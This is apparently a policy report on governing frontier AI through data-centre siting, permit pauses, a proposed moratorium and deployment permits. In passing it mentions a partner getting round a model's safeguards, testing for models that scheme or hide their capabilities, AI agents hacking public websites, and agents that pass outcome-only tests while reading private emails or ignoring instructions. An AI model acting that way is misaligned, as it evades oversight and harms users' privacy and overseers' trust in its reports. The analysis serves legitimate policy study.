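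| Protection of model weights | Required standards | None |
| Testing and assessments | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute and regular assessments | None |
| Checks on investors | Reports and restrictions | None |
| Competition and small firms | Advice from the Attorney General, a place for a small consortium and plans to share capacity | None |

The July order put nothing in place of the duty to protect model weights, though it does mention security. A project can qualify because it "protects national security", and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations". But force protection means keeping the base and its personnel safe, and a data centre could meet that requirement while its tenants' models remained open to remote theft. Some testing has continued under CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, which do not depend on where a company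 trains its models.

The order's rule on environmental review may even discourage agencies from adding conditions. Federal aid does not trigger a review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control when the aid covers less than half the cost. An agency that wrote detailed security terms into a loan might appear to have that control, and so expose the project to the review the order is meant to avoid. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, but a cautious official might leave the terms out.

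### Federal sites since July 2025

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. The day after the July order, it named four to develop first, according to the law firm Pillsbury: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In March 2026 the department announced a project at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio. The armed forces have also been offering land.

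| Site | Chosen developer | Planned size | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | A group led by Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease in phases |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations; first operations planned for fiscal 2027 |
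| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | about 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations; first operations planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Nine more Army bases | None yet | Varies | Bids due on 18 January 2027 |

Most of these projects are still plans. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* called its March 2026 selections conditional, and EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) notes that they led to negotiations, not a finalized lease. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that Amentum still needed to agree on a lease, obtain permits and pass safety and security reviews for the Savannah River site. None of the announcements reports that construction has begun.

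The agencies' published conditions mainly concern electricity and money. At Paducah, new power plants and batteries must supply more electricity than the data centre needs, so that the surplus can go to the regional grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement.

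In October 2025, the Air Force offered about 3,000 acres at five bases for AI data centres. *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids* (Freeman, 2025) reports that the Air Force asked bidders for projects worth at least $500 million, a fair market rent and evidence that they had already completed major AI data centres. The leases would probably last 50 years, and the work did not have to be connected to defence.

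The Army's November 2026 offer gives priority to projects that combine a power plant with a data centre. Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Legal 500's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation And Data Center Development At Nine Bases* (2026) reports that the Army most wants secure data centres that can handle classified work, and warns bidders to consider cybersecurity duties and supply-chain restrictions.

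Of these conditions, the Army's preference for classified facilities comes closest to protecting model weights, because such facilities must tightly control who can enter and what they can copy. But it is only a preference, and ordinary AI data centres are the Army's second choice. Any extra protection might also cover only the rooms that handle classified work, while the company trains commercial models elsewhere on the site.

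The chosen developers are mostly investors and infrastructure companies, not firms that build AI models. Amentum's partner at Savannah River, DC BLOX, provides data centres and fibre networks to other companies. When the Energy Department announced that it had chosen Brookfield for Paducah, the company was still discussing who would use the space, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The government had therefore picked a developer for a project costing more than $100 billion without knowing whose models would run there. About 70% of that money is for chips, servers and other equipment, and the tenants' plans for that equipment will largely determine the project's effect on AI risk.

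### The alternative of private land

A company will accept security duties in return for a federal site only if the site's advantage over the best private one is worth at least what the duties cost. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which needs a benefit worth $300 million to cover its security programme, is building a 100,000-chip cluster. If a private site would take 24 months and a federal site 20, the four months saved are worth about $375 million, and the company accepts. If the government then speeds up permits on private land so that the private site takes 22 months, the federal site saves only two months, worth about $188 million, and the company refuses even though the federal offer has not changed.

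The July order weakened the bargain by directing the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits on private as well as federal land without requiring security measures in return. A government that later wanted to bring back the duties would have less to offer.

Federal sites may not be much faster. Brookfield does not expect to finish at Paducah until 2031, by which time the chips used in today's largest clusters will be out of date. Former nuclear sites have power lines and plenty of land, but Paducah also has contaminated groundwater, and the department expects the clean-up to last until 2065. Fort Bliss could be much quicker if Carlyle meets its target. Federal land also becomes more attractive when states and local authorities restrict data centres elsewhere.

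An optional bargain also tends to attract the companies that least need its security requirements. A developer that already has strong security can meet them for little extra money, while a careless one would have to spend more and is more likely to choose private land. The government might then report that every model on its sites was well protected, even though the models easiest to steal were elsewhere.

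Officials would have more influence if they attached the duties to forms of help that companies cannot buy, such as priority for scarce turbines. They could also require security measures from any large AI data centre, wherever it is, that wants the July order's faster permits. These requirements would have a stronger legal basis in a lease or loan, where the government is a party to the contract, than in a pollution permit, because the agency that issues the permit may have no authority to ask about model weights. A company could still refuse and go through the ordinary process, but it would lose time to rivals that agreed.

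### Checking compliance after construction

A faster permit is a poor basis for long-term duties, because the company has received the whole benefit by the time it starts training. A lease is better, since the government remains the landlord and can keep the right to inspect. That right could last for decades, but the security standards written into the lease would soon be out of date. A company that replaces its chips every five years would install ten generations during a 50-year lease, so the standards should change with the hardware, as the January order intended for military sites.

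Some duties are easy to check. An inspector can see whether a door is locked, count the chips and ask for staff screening records. It is harder to tell whether the model weights are secure, because administrators can change access settings in minutes and a developer may keep other copies in less secure buildings. Inspectors would need access to security logs and the right to attempt a break-in without warning. The duty to secure the weights would also have to apply to every copy of a model trained at the site.

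Testing the models requires the tenants' cooperation. A landlord like Brookfield may not know what its tenants are training, and they may be reluctant to tell it. The federal lease could forbid the landlord from renting a large cluster to any developer that had not signed its own testing agreement with CAISI. CAISI could then test the models directly, and the landlord would only have to check that each tenant had signed.

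Enforcement is the weakest part of the bargain. The government could end the lease of a company that broke the rules, but an Army base may rely on the company's power plant in an emergency. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army is also providing land in exchange for access to computing power. The company knows that a commander who needs both its power and its computing has good reason to overlook a failed security inspection.

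Smaller penalties would be more believable. The government could raise the rent after a failed inspection, or forbid new training runs until the company fixes the problem while letting the power plant and existing services keep running. At Savannah River, the government plans to lease the land in phases. It could withhold each new phase until independent inspectors had approved the security of the previous one, which would give the developer a reason to comply for as long as it wanted to expand.

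## Halting or slowing data centre permits

In 2026 several American states and dozens of towns restricted new data centres, mostly because residents were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Any effect these restrictions have on AI risk is a side effect. The exception is a bill in Congress that would stop construction because of the dangers of AI.

### The restrictions in force

New York became the first state to halt permits on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. That threshold is a sixth of the power xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025. The pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but her order sets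 no deadline. The pause does not affect projects that need only local approval or whose applications were complete by the day she signed the order. The legislature has passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, and Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

Pennsylvania slowed permits without halting them. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) lets the state's environmental department issue permits for a large data centre only after the project has its local approvals. Officials review applications as they arrive if the company signs an agreement on energy costs, openness, jobs and pollution, but wait for the local approvals before starting their review if it refuses.

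Texas imposed two pauses on data centres. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of those seeking a grid connection, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting large ones start drawing power. In September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres. Regulators resumed those permits on 16 November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

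California chose to regulate data centres rather than impose a pause. Its seven new laws require them to report their energy use, show where their water will come from and pay for grid upgrades, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026).

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 local ballot measures that limited development and one that favoured it. The most common type caps a data centre's power demand, usually at 25 megawatts (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). A 25-megawatt cap in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a planned $2 billion Amazon data centre (Common Dreams, *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*). Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether, and only another public vote can reverse the ban (GovTech, *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers*, 2026). Outside the US,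 Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for about a year in 2019, then resumed approvals with limits on their location and power use.

| Place | Size affected | Duration | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50 megawatts or more | Until the study is finished, about a year | Grid costs, water, air, noise |
| Pennsylvania | Over 25 megawatts | No end date | Energy bills, local consent, jobs, pollution |
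| Texas (grid pause) | 75 megawatts or more | No announced end by late November | Grid reliability, subsidies, water, neighbours |
| California | 10 megawatts for energy reports; any size for water rules | Permanent, from January 2027 | Electricity rates, water, labour standards |
| US towns and counties | Often over 25 megawatts | From 180 days to permanent | Power, size, local consent |

### What the permits depend on

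None of these measures makes a permit depend on the safety of the AI systems a data centre will run. Pennsylvania's agreement covers energy, openness, jobs and the environment. New York's study covers energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists questions about subsidies, power, water, neighbours and ownership, but none about model testing or protection against theft.

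Pennsylvania's order could still help officials find out who uses large clusters. Each year, data centres must report the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half its capacity. This wording may let a landlord name itself and leave out its main tenant. Officials learn less about tenants from California's energy law, because it makes whoever runs the whole building report and bars officials from revealing an individual customer's energy use.

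The size thresholds are a better guide to a data centre's load on the grid than to its AI risk. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power, a 49-megawatt data centre could hold about 33,000 AI chips. If each worked at the rate assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, together they would take about nine days to perform 10^25 training operations, the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. New York's pause would not cover that data centre, but it would cover a 60-megawatt one used to stream films.

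Pennsylvania's agreements would be a practical place to add a duty to protect model weights, because companies sign them in return for a quicker review. As with the federal leases, the duty would have to bind tenants as well as landlords.

### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill in March 2026. The June text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site over 20 megawatts with the liquid cooling or high-power server racks typical of AI. Existing data centres could keep operating. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether a company could replace old chips with faster ones.

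The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that ensure three things and expressly lift the ban:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of local communities.

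Only the first condition deals directly with misuse or loss of control, and it applies to products before release. A company could still train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it internally. The bill also requires quarterly public reports on each AI data centre's finances, energy, water and jobs, but not on which models companies train there or how they guard them.

Combining the conditions could delay safety rules as well as data centres. Legislators who agreed on how to test AI models might still disagree about job losses, and construction could not resume until they had settled both. The conditions are closer to a political promise than a legal guarantee, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

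The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws covering all three subjects, so the ban would be almost complete at first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

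The bill has not become law. The Trump administration is trying to speed up AI construction (Greenberg Traurig, *The Circular Data Center*, 2026) and is unlikely to accept a halt. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### From a refused permit to a slower model

A refused or delayed permit keeps planned capacity out of use. If companies cannot replace that capacity, they compete for less compute than they expected, and the price of compute rises. They may then train smaller models or charge users more, and researchers get fewer machine hours for the same money.

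It is hard to measure how much capacity New York's permit pause holds back, because companies often request grid connections they never use. The state had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT sorted its requests in September and placed 66.4 gigawatts, about 13% of the total, in its top tier. If the same share of New York's requests were equally firm, the pause would affect about 1.6 gigawatts. This is a rough guess based on another state's queue, and the pause won't apply to some of those projects. For comparison, Virginia had 11.3 gigawatts of data centres in operation, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

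The evidence on prices is also weak. The National Law Review's article on the November votes cites early market commentary that existing data centres are becoming more valuable and that their owners may be able to charge higher rents. This fits the theory, but commentary is much weaker evidence than records of what tenants pay.

The table illustrates how large the effects could be. As in the earlier estimate for tax exemptions, it assumes that the world's compute would normally grow from 100 units to 250 in a year and that demand has a price elasticity of 1.5. The last two columns show how much later the total reaches 250 and how much higher the price is at the end of the year.

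| Restriction lasting one year | Blocked share of new compute | Rebuilt elsewhere | Delay | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local pauses | 10% | None | 3–4 weeks | 4% |
| State and local pauses | 10% | Two-thirds | About 8 days | 1% |
| National moratorium | 75% | None | About 8 months | 49% |
| National moratorium | 75% | Half | About 3 months | 19% |

The 75% is the United States' share of AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset, and the other shares are invented. Current state and local pauses may well block less than 10%. On these numbers, they barely change the pace of AI development, while a national moratorium could change it considerably. In Jensen and colleagues' model, such a change would make AI safer only if the safety tax is high.

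### How developers can avoid the delay

A developer that cannot get a permit in New York can apply in another state, such as Ohio. It remains under the same federal law there, so the move changes little about AI risk. Moving is getting harder as restrictions spread. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that at least 15 other states are considering a ban or pause. In Virginia, the largest data centre market, Loudoun County's board has voted to pause new applications (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). If enough states restrict permits, more of the construction may go abroad.

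Developers can also protect training from a pause by cutting the compute they use to serve users. Suppose a company expects to have 100 units of compute, with 30 for training and 70 for serving users, but a pause leaves it with 94. It can keep all 30 for training by cutting the compute for serving users to 64. It would lose revenue, but a company in a close race might accept the loss to keep its next model on schedule.

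Independent safety researchers have less room to adjust than the leading developers. If prices rose by 49%, a university group with a fixed budget for rented machines would get about a third fewer hours. A national pause could therefore weaken independent safety research while the leading developers protected their most important training runs. Free public machines would reduce this effect, but the bill could also block new ones, because its definition of an AI data centre doesn't exempt public research.

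Better algorithms would also make up for some of the missing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year, so developers' effective compute grows about sevenfold. A complete freeze on hardware would therefore slow the growth of effective compute from about 2.8 doublings a year to 1.5. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or smaller, because more expensive compute gives developers more reason to look for ways to use less of it.

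On-site power lets companies avoid a pause on grid connections. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the projects still going ahead in Texas tend to have their own power and a committed customer. One is the Stargate campus in Abilene, where Oracle has delivered six of eight buildings. Another is a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. Gas plants still need air pollution permits, so a halt on environmental permits can block projects that a grid pause can't. But Texas regulators mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants for data centres within days of Abbott's order, according to environmental groups cited by Kern. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

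Companies may build faster after a pause than they did before it, because they can use the wait to secure land, finance and local approvals, then start many projects at once. Chips will also have improved. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that spends its money a year later gets about 40% more compute. AI capability could then rise more abruptly than it would have without the pause, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models. Shortages of turbines, transformers and construction workers would limit how quickly companies could catch up.

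Companies may also rush to build before a pause begins. In Texas, they have from mid-November until Hinojosa takes office in January to get environmental permits. SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. New York avoided such a rush by starting its pause on the day Hochul signed the order.

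### Time and bargaining power

Sanders's office argues that slowing AI development would give democracy a chance to catch up. If the compute used for training doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, compute grows 16-fold in that time. A pause could let legislators write rules for current models, and let safety researchers finish testing those models before newer ones replace them.

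A pause also gives companies a reason to negotiate. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a six-month delay would cost a company that has already bought the chips for a 100,000-chip cluster about $564 million, more than the whole security programme in the earlier example. A government could offer to lift the pause for each company once it had strong security and independent testing, whereas the moratorium bill would make every company wait for Congress.

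New York offers some evidence that the threat of a strict rule can make a moderate one acceptable to industry. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's pause because it prefers the pause to the legislature's stricter bill. But Hochul has used the pause to seek better terms on energy and local benefits, not on AI safety. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, partly because she thought it might conflict with free-speech law.

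Pausing permits helps only if officials use the extra time. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, asked why she needed a pause to write rules after four years in office. In Texas, environmental regulators restarted permits weeks before the audit findings were due. A pause meant to reduce AI risk would need a timetable for the safety rules and a team qualified to write them.

### Weaker rules and stronger rivals

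The greatest danger of a national pause is that it could move frontier AI to places with weaker security rules, where the American government has less influence. If American data centres stopped buying chips, compute would become scarcer in the United States. Chip manufacturers would also look for other customers and might cut their prices, which would help foreign developers.

The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this, and it makes the proposal much stronger than a building ban alone. It would work best against countries that depend on American technology. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so its effect would also depend on how far US export law could control goods made abroad. The ban could do little about the chips China makes for itself, and other countries might start buying Chinese chips instead.

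The United States had about five times as much AI supercomputer performance as China in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. If American capacity stopped growing while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would have half as much as the United States after one year and would catch up after about 21 months. China probably can't grow that fast while its access to advanced chips is limited. If its capacity doubled each year instead, it would catch up after about 28 months.

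On these assumptions, a one-year pause would shrink the American lead without ending it. The smaller lead could raise risk, since in Jensen and colleagues' model developers who are nearly level spend less on safety. The moratorium bill has no time limit, so the United States could lose its whole lead during a long disagreement in Congress. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of a slowdown, and both said they would favour one if other countries slowed down too. An agreement with China would meet that condition, but the bill would stop American construction even without one.

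## Permission to release or operate an AI system

The moratorium bill's first condition, federal approval of AI products before their release, would be a deployment permit. A deployment permit applies to the AI system itself, so a regulator can respond to what the system does as well as to how much compute it took to train. China and California already require permission for some kinds of AI. The EU relies mostly on companies' own checks and on regulators' powers to intervene. The United States has no federal permit for AI models, and the June 2026 order expressly avoids creating one.

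### The steps of a permit

Every permit requirement needs a condition that triggers it, such as an amount of training compute, a type of use or an offer to the general public. A company that meets the condition submits evidence about its system. The regulator, an outside laboratory or the company itself then tests the system against a standard. The rules may set a deadline for the decision, and they should specify when officials can withdraw permission and how the company can get it back.

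Permits differ from weaker controls mainly in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Control | What the company does before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Applies and waits for approval | The system stays off the market |
| Registration | Gives officials details of the system | The company can release it |
| Self-certification | Checks the system and declares that it meets the rules | The company can release it |
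| Power to intervene | Nothing | The system stays on the market |

A permit requirement with a review deadline can end up only delaying a model's release. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would prevent a slow agency from blocking a safe model, but if the agency had too few testers, developers could also release dangerous models.

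California and Illinois have chosen weaker controls that don't require developers to get approval before a release. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

### China's filing system

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The developer assesses its own system and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's national office makes the final decision. Although this is legally a filing, it works as a permit because a developer normally cannot launch the service until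 the process is complete. An app that uses another company's approved model needs only a simpler registration.

An official standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. At least 90% of its answers to a broader set of test questions must be acceptable. The standard covers 31 risks. Most concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations or infringements of personal rights, and none concerns loss of control.

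The pass mark would also be too low for dangerous knowledge. If a model answers 5% of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and that local offices had registered another 105 apps. These totals exclude refusals, so they do not show how often the CAC stops a harmful product. The first approvals came about two weeks after the rules took effect and went to Baidu and to start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Other developers waited much longer. One in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

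The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore run a very capable model internally without filing anything.

### Europe's checks and powers

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Most developers of high-risk systems will certify their own systems. They must test the system, keep technical records, declare that it complies and enter it in an EU database. An outside body must check some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A developer that substantially changes a system must assess it again.

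The EU has postponed these checks until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The EU therefore has no approval times or refusals to compare with China's yet.

The EU has stronger powers over general-purpose models, but it mostly uses them after release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations, but it does not have to wait for a reply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. If necessary, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

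This could give the Commission a lot of influence over a model that a company runs on its own servers. It would be much less useful against a model whose weights the company has published, because a recall order cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. The Commission may also hesitate to withdraw a model on which thousands of European businesses depend. A permit required before release avoids some of that pressure, because businesses don't yet depend on the model.

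### How Cruise gained and lost its permits

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Companies first test with a safety driver, then without one, and finally apply to offer a service.

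Cruise received its DMV permit for driverless testing in October 2020 and one for commercial service in September 2021. The second permit limited Cruise's cars to certain San Francisco streets, at night and at up to 30 miles an hour. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise charge fares. In December 2022 the company applied to charge fares across the city at all hours, and the commission agreed in August 2023, despite objections from the city's fire and transport officials. A week after the vote, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated.

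On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day, but the DMV said the company showed them only the first part of the video and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection might have interrupted the playback, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

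The DMV suspended both driverless permits on 24 October, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended the permit it had issued the same day. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and then recalled 950 cars to update their software. It never got the California permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

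The permits let officials take a dangerous service off the road without first winning a court case. But the cars remained in service for 22 days after the crash, largely because the regulator depended on Cruise for evidence. The permits also gave the state far more power than fines did. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties to the commission and federal authorities, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company.

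California has since made its rules more detailed. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also let emergency services order their cars out of an area. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars and more data from companies. It also proposed giving itself powers to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location without suspending the whole permit. Smaller penalties are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a service that thousands of people use.

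### The shutdown of Fable 5

The US government has no permit system for AI models, but it has already withdrawn permission to use two of them. The Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign persons from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, even inside the United States (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)). A partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic thought the flaw was less serious than the government did. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours.

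The department lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed in the model.

The government acted much faster than the DMV had against Cruise. But the DMV had published its grounds for suspending a permit, whereas Anthropic had no public standard to meet or deadline for a decision. Five Democratic senators asked in a letter how a company could present evidence and appeal, and how officials would distinguish a single jailbreak from an unacceptable capability (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

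The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They cited a Chinese laboratory's share price, which roughly doubled after the shutdown. This shows at most that investors expected customers to switch, but the concern is reasonable because a hospital or bank cannot easily plan around a model that might suddenly become unavailable.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

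On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Testers would look for signs of loss of control, weaponisation and "scheming", which includes a model hiding its real capabilities. They would attack the model as skilled criminals or spies might and give the developer a report on the model's risks.

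The bill would bar developers from releasing a covered system without complying, and would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for doing so, with no upper limit. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, about 5% of the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after receiving a report that it might help terrorists. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not make clear whether a developer that has cooperated fully must wait for the results. It is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to a full permit. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls it a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers must provide information and face a penalty if they refuse, and predicts that it will grow into active regulation.

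That growth is part of the plan, which would require the department to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing models before setting a standard would let legislators base the standard on test results, but models would be on sale in the meantime without having to meet one.

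Congress could draw on several bills, including this one. The table's descriptions of three others come from MeriTalk and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | Main power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing, with no pass mark | Tests can start once training begins; the ban covers only release |
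| American AI Security Act | NSA review and recommendations | Before release and after substantial changes |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | During development, release or internal use, if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to shut systems down | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |

None of these bills has become law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026)). In September its sponsors pressed for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election (Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026)).

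Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader law that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The same day, Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked Warner's attempt to pass a separate AI safety bill without a formal vote (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

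Like the moratorium bill, these bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, but most Senate bills need 60 votes and President Trump opposes measures that might slow the industry. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in early December that legislators had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

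### What a permit can catch

A permit requirement can stop a dangerous release only if the tests find the danger. Suppose two in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and the tests catch half of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, officials would block one dangerous model and about five safe ones, and approve the other dangerous model. Blocking the safe models could still be justified if a dangerous release might cause a catastrophe. But customers may take fewer precautions with a model that the government has approved, in which case the dangerous model that passed would do more harm than if no permit had been required.

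Tests are particularly weak for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, says earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight. An agent could pass even if it had read private emails or ignored an instruction in the process.

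Permits are better at forcing disclosure, since a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to answer questions. Cruise's case shows that officials also need evidence the company cannot select, such as logs they can access directly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give officials that kind of access, but it would also let one department collect the weights of every frontier model. Testing the models on the developers' machines would leave fewer copies to steal.

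### Newcomers, updates and internal use

A compute threshold spares most small firms the cost of a permit. Even all of Isambard-AI, running for a year, would perform fewer than 10^26 operations. A start-up that crossed the threshold would suffer more from a delay than an established rival already selling older models. If it spent $20 million a month while waiting for its first revenue, a 60-day review would cost it $40 million. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers anyone who substantially modifies a large model, so a small company that adapted an open one could have to take part.

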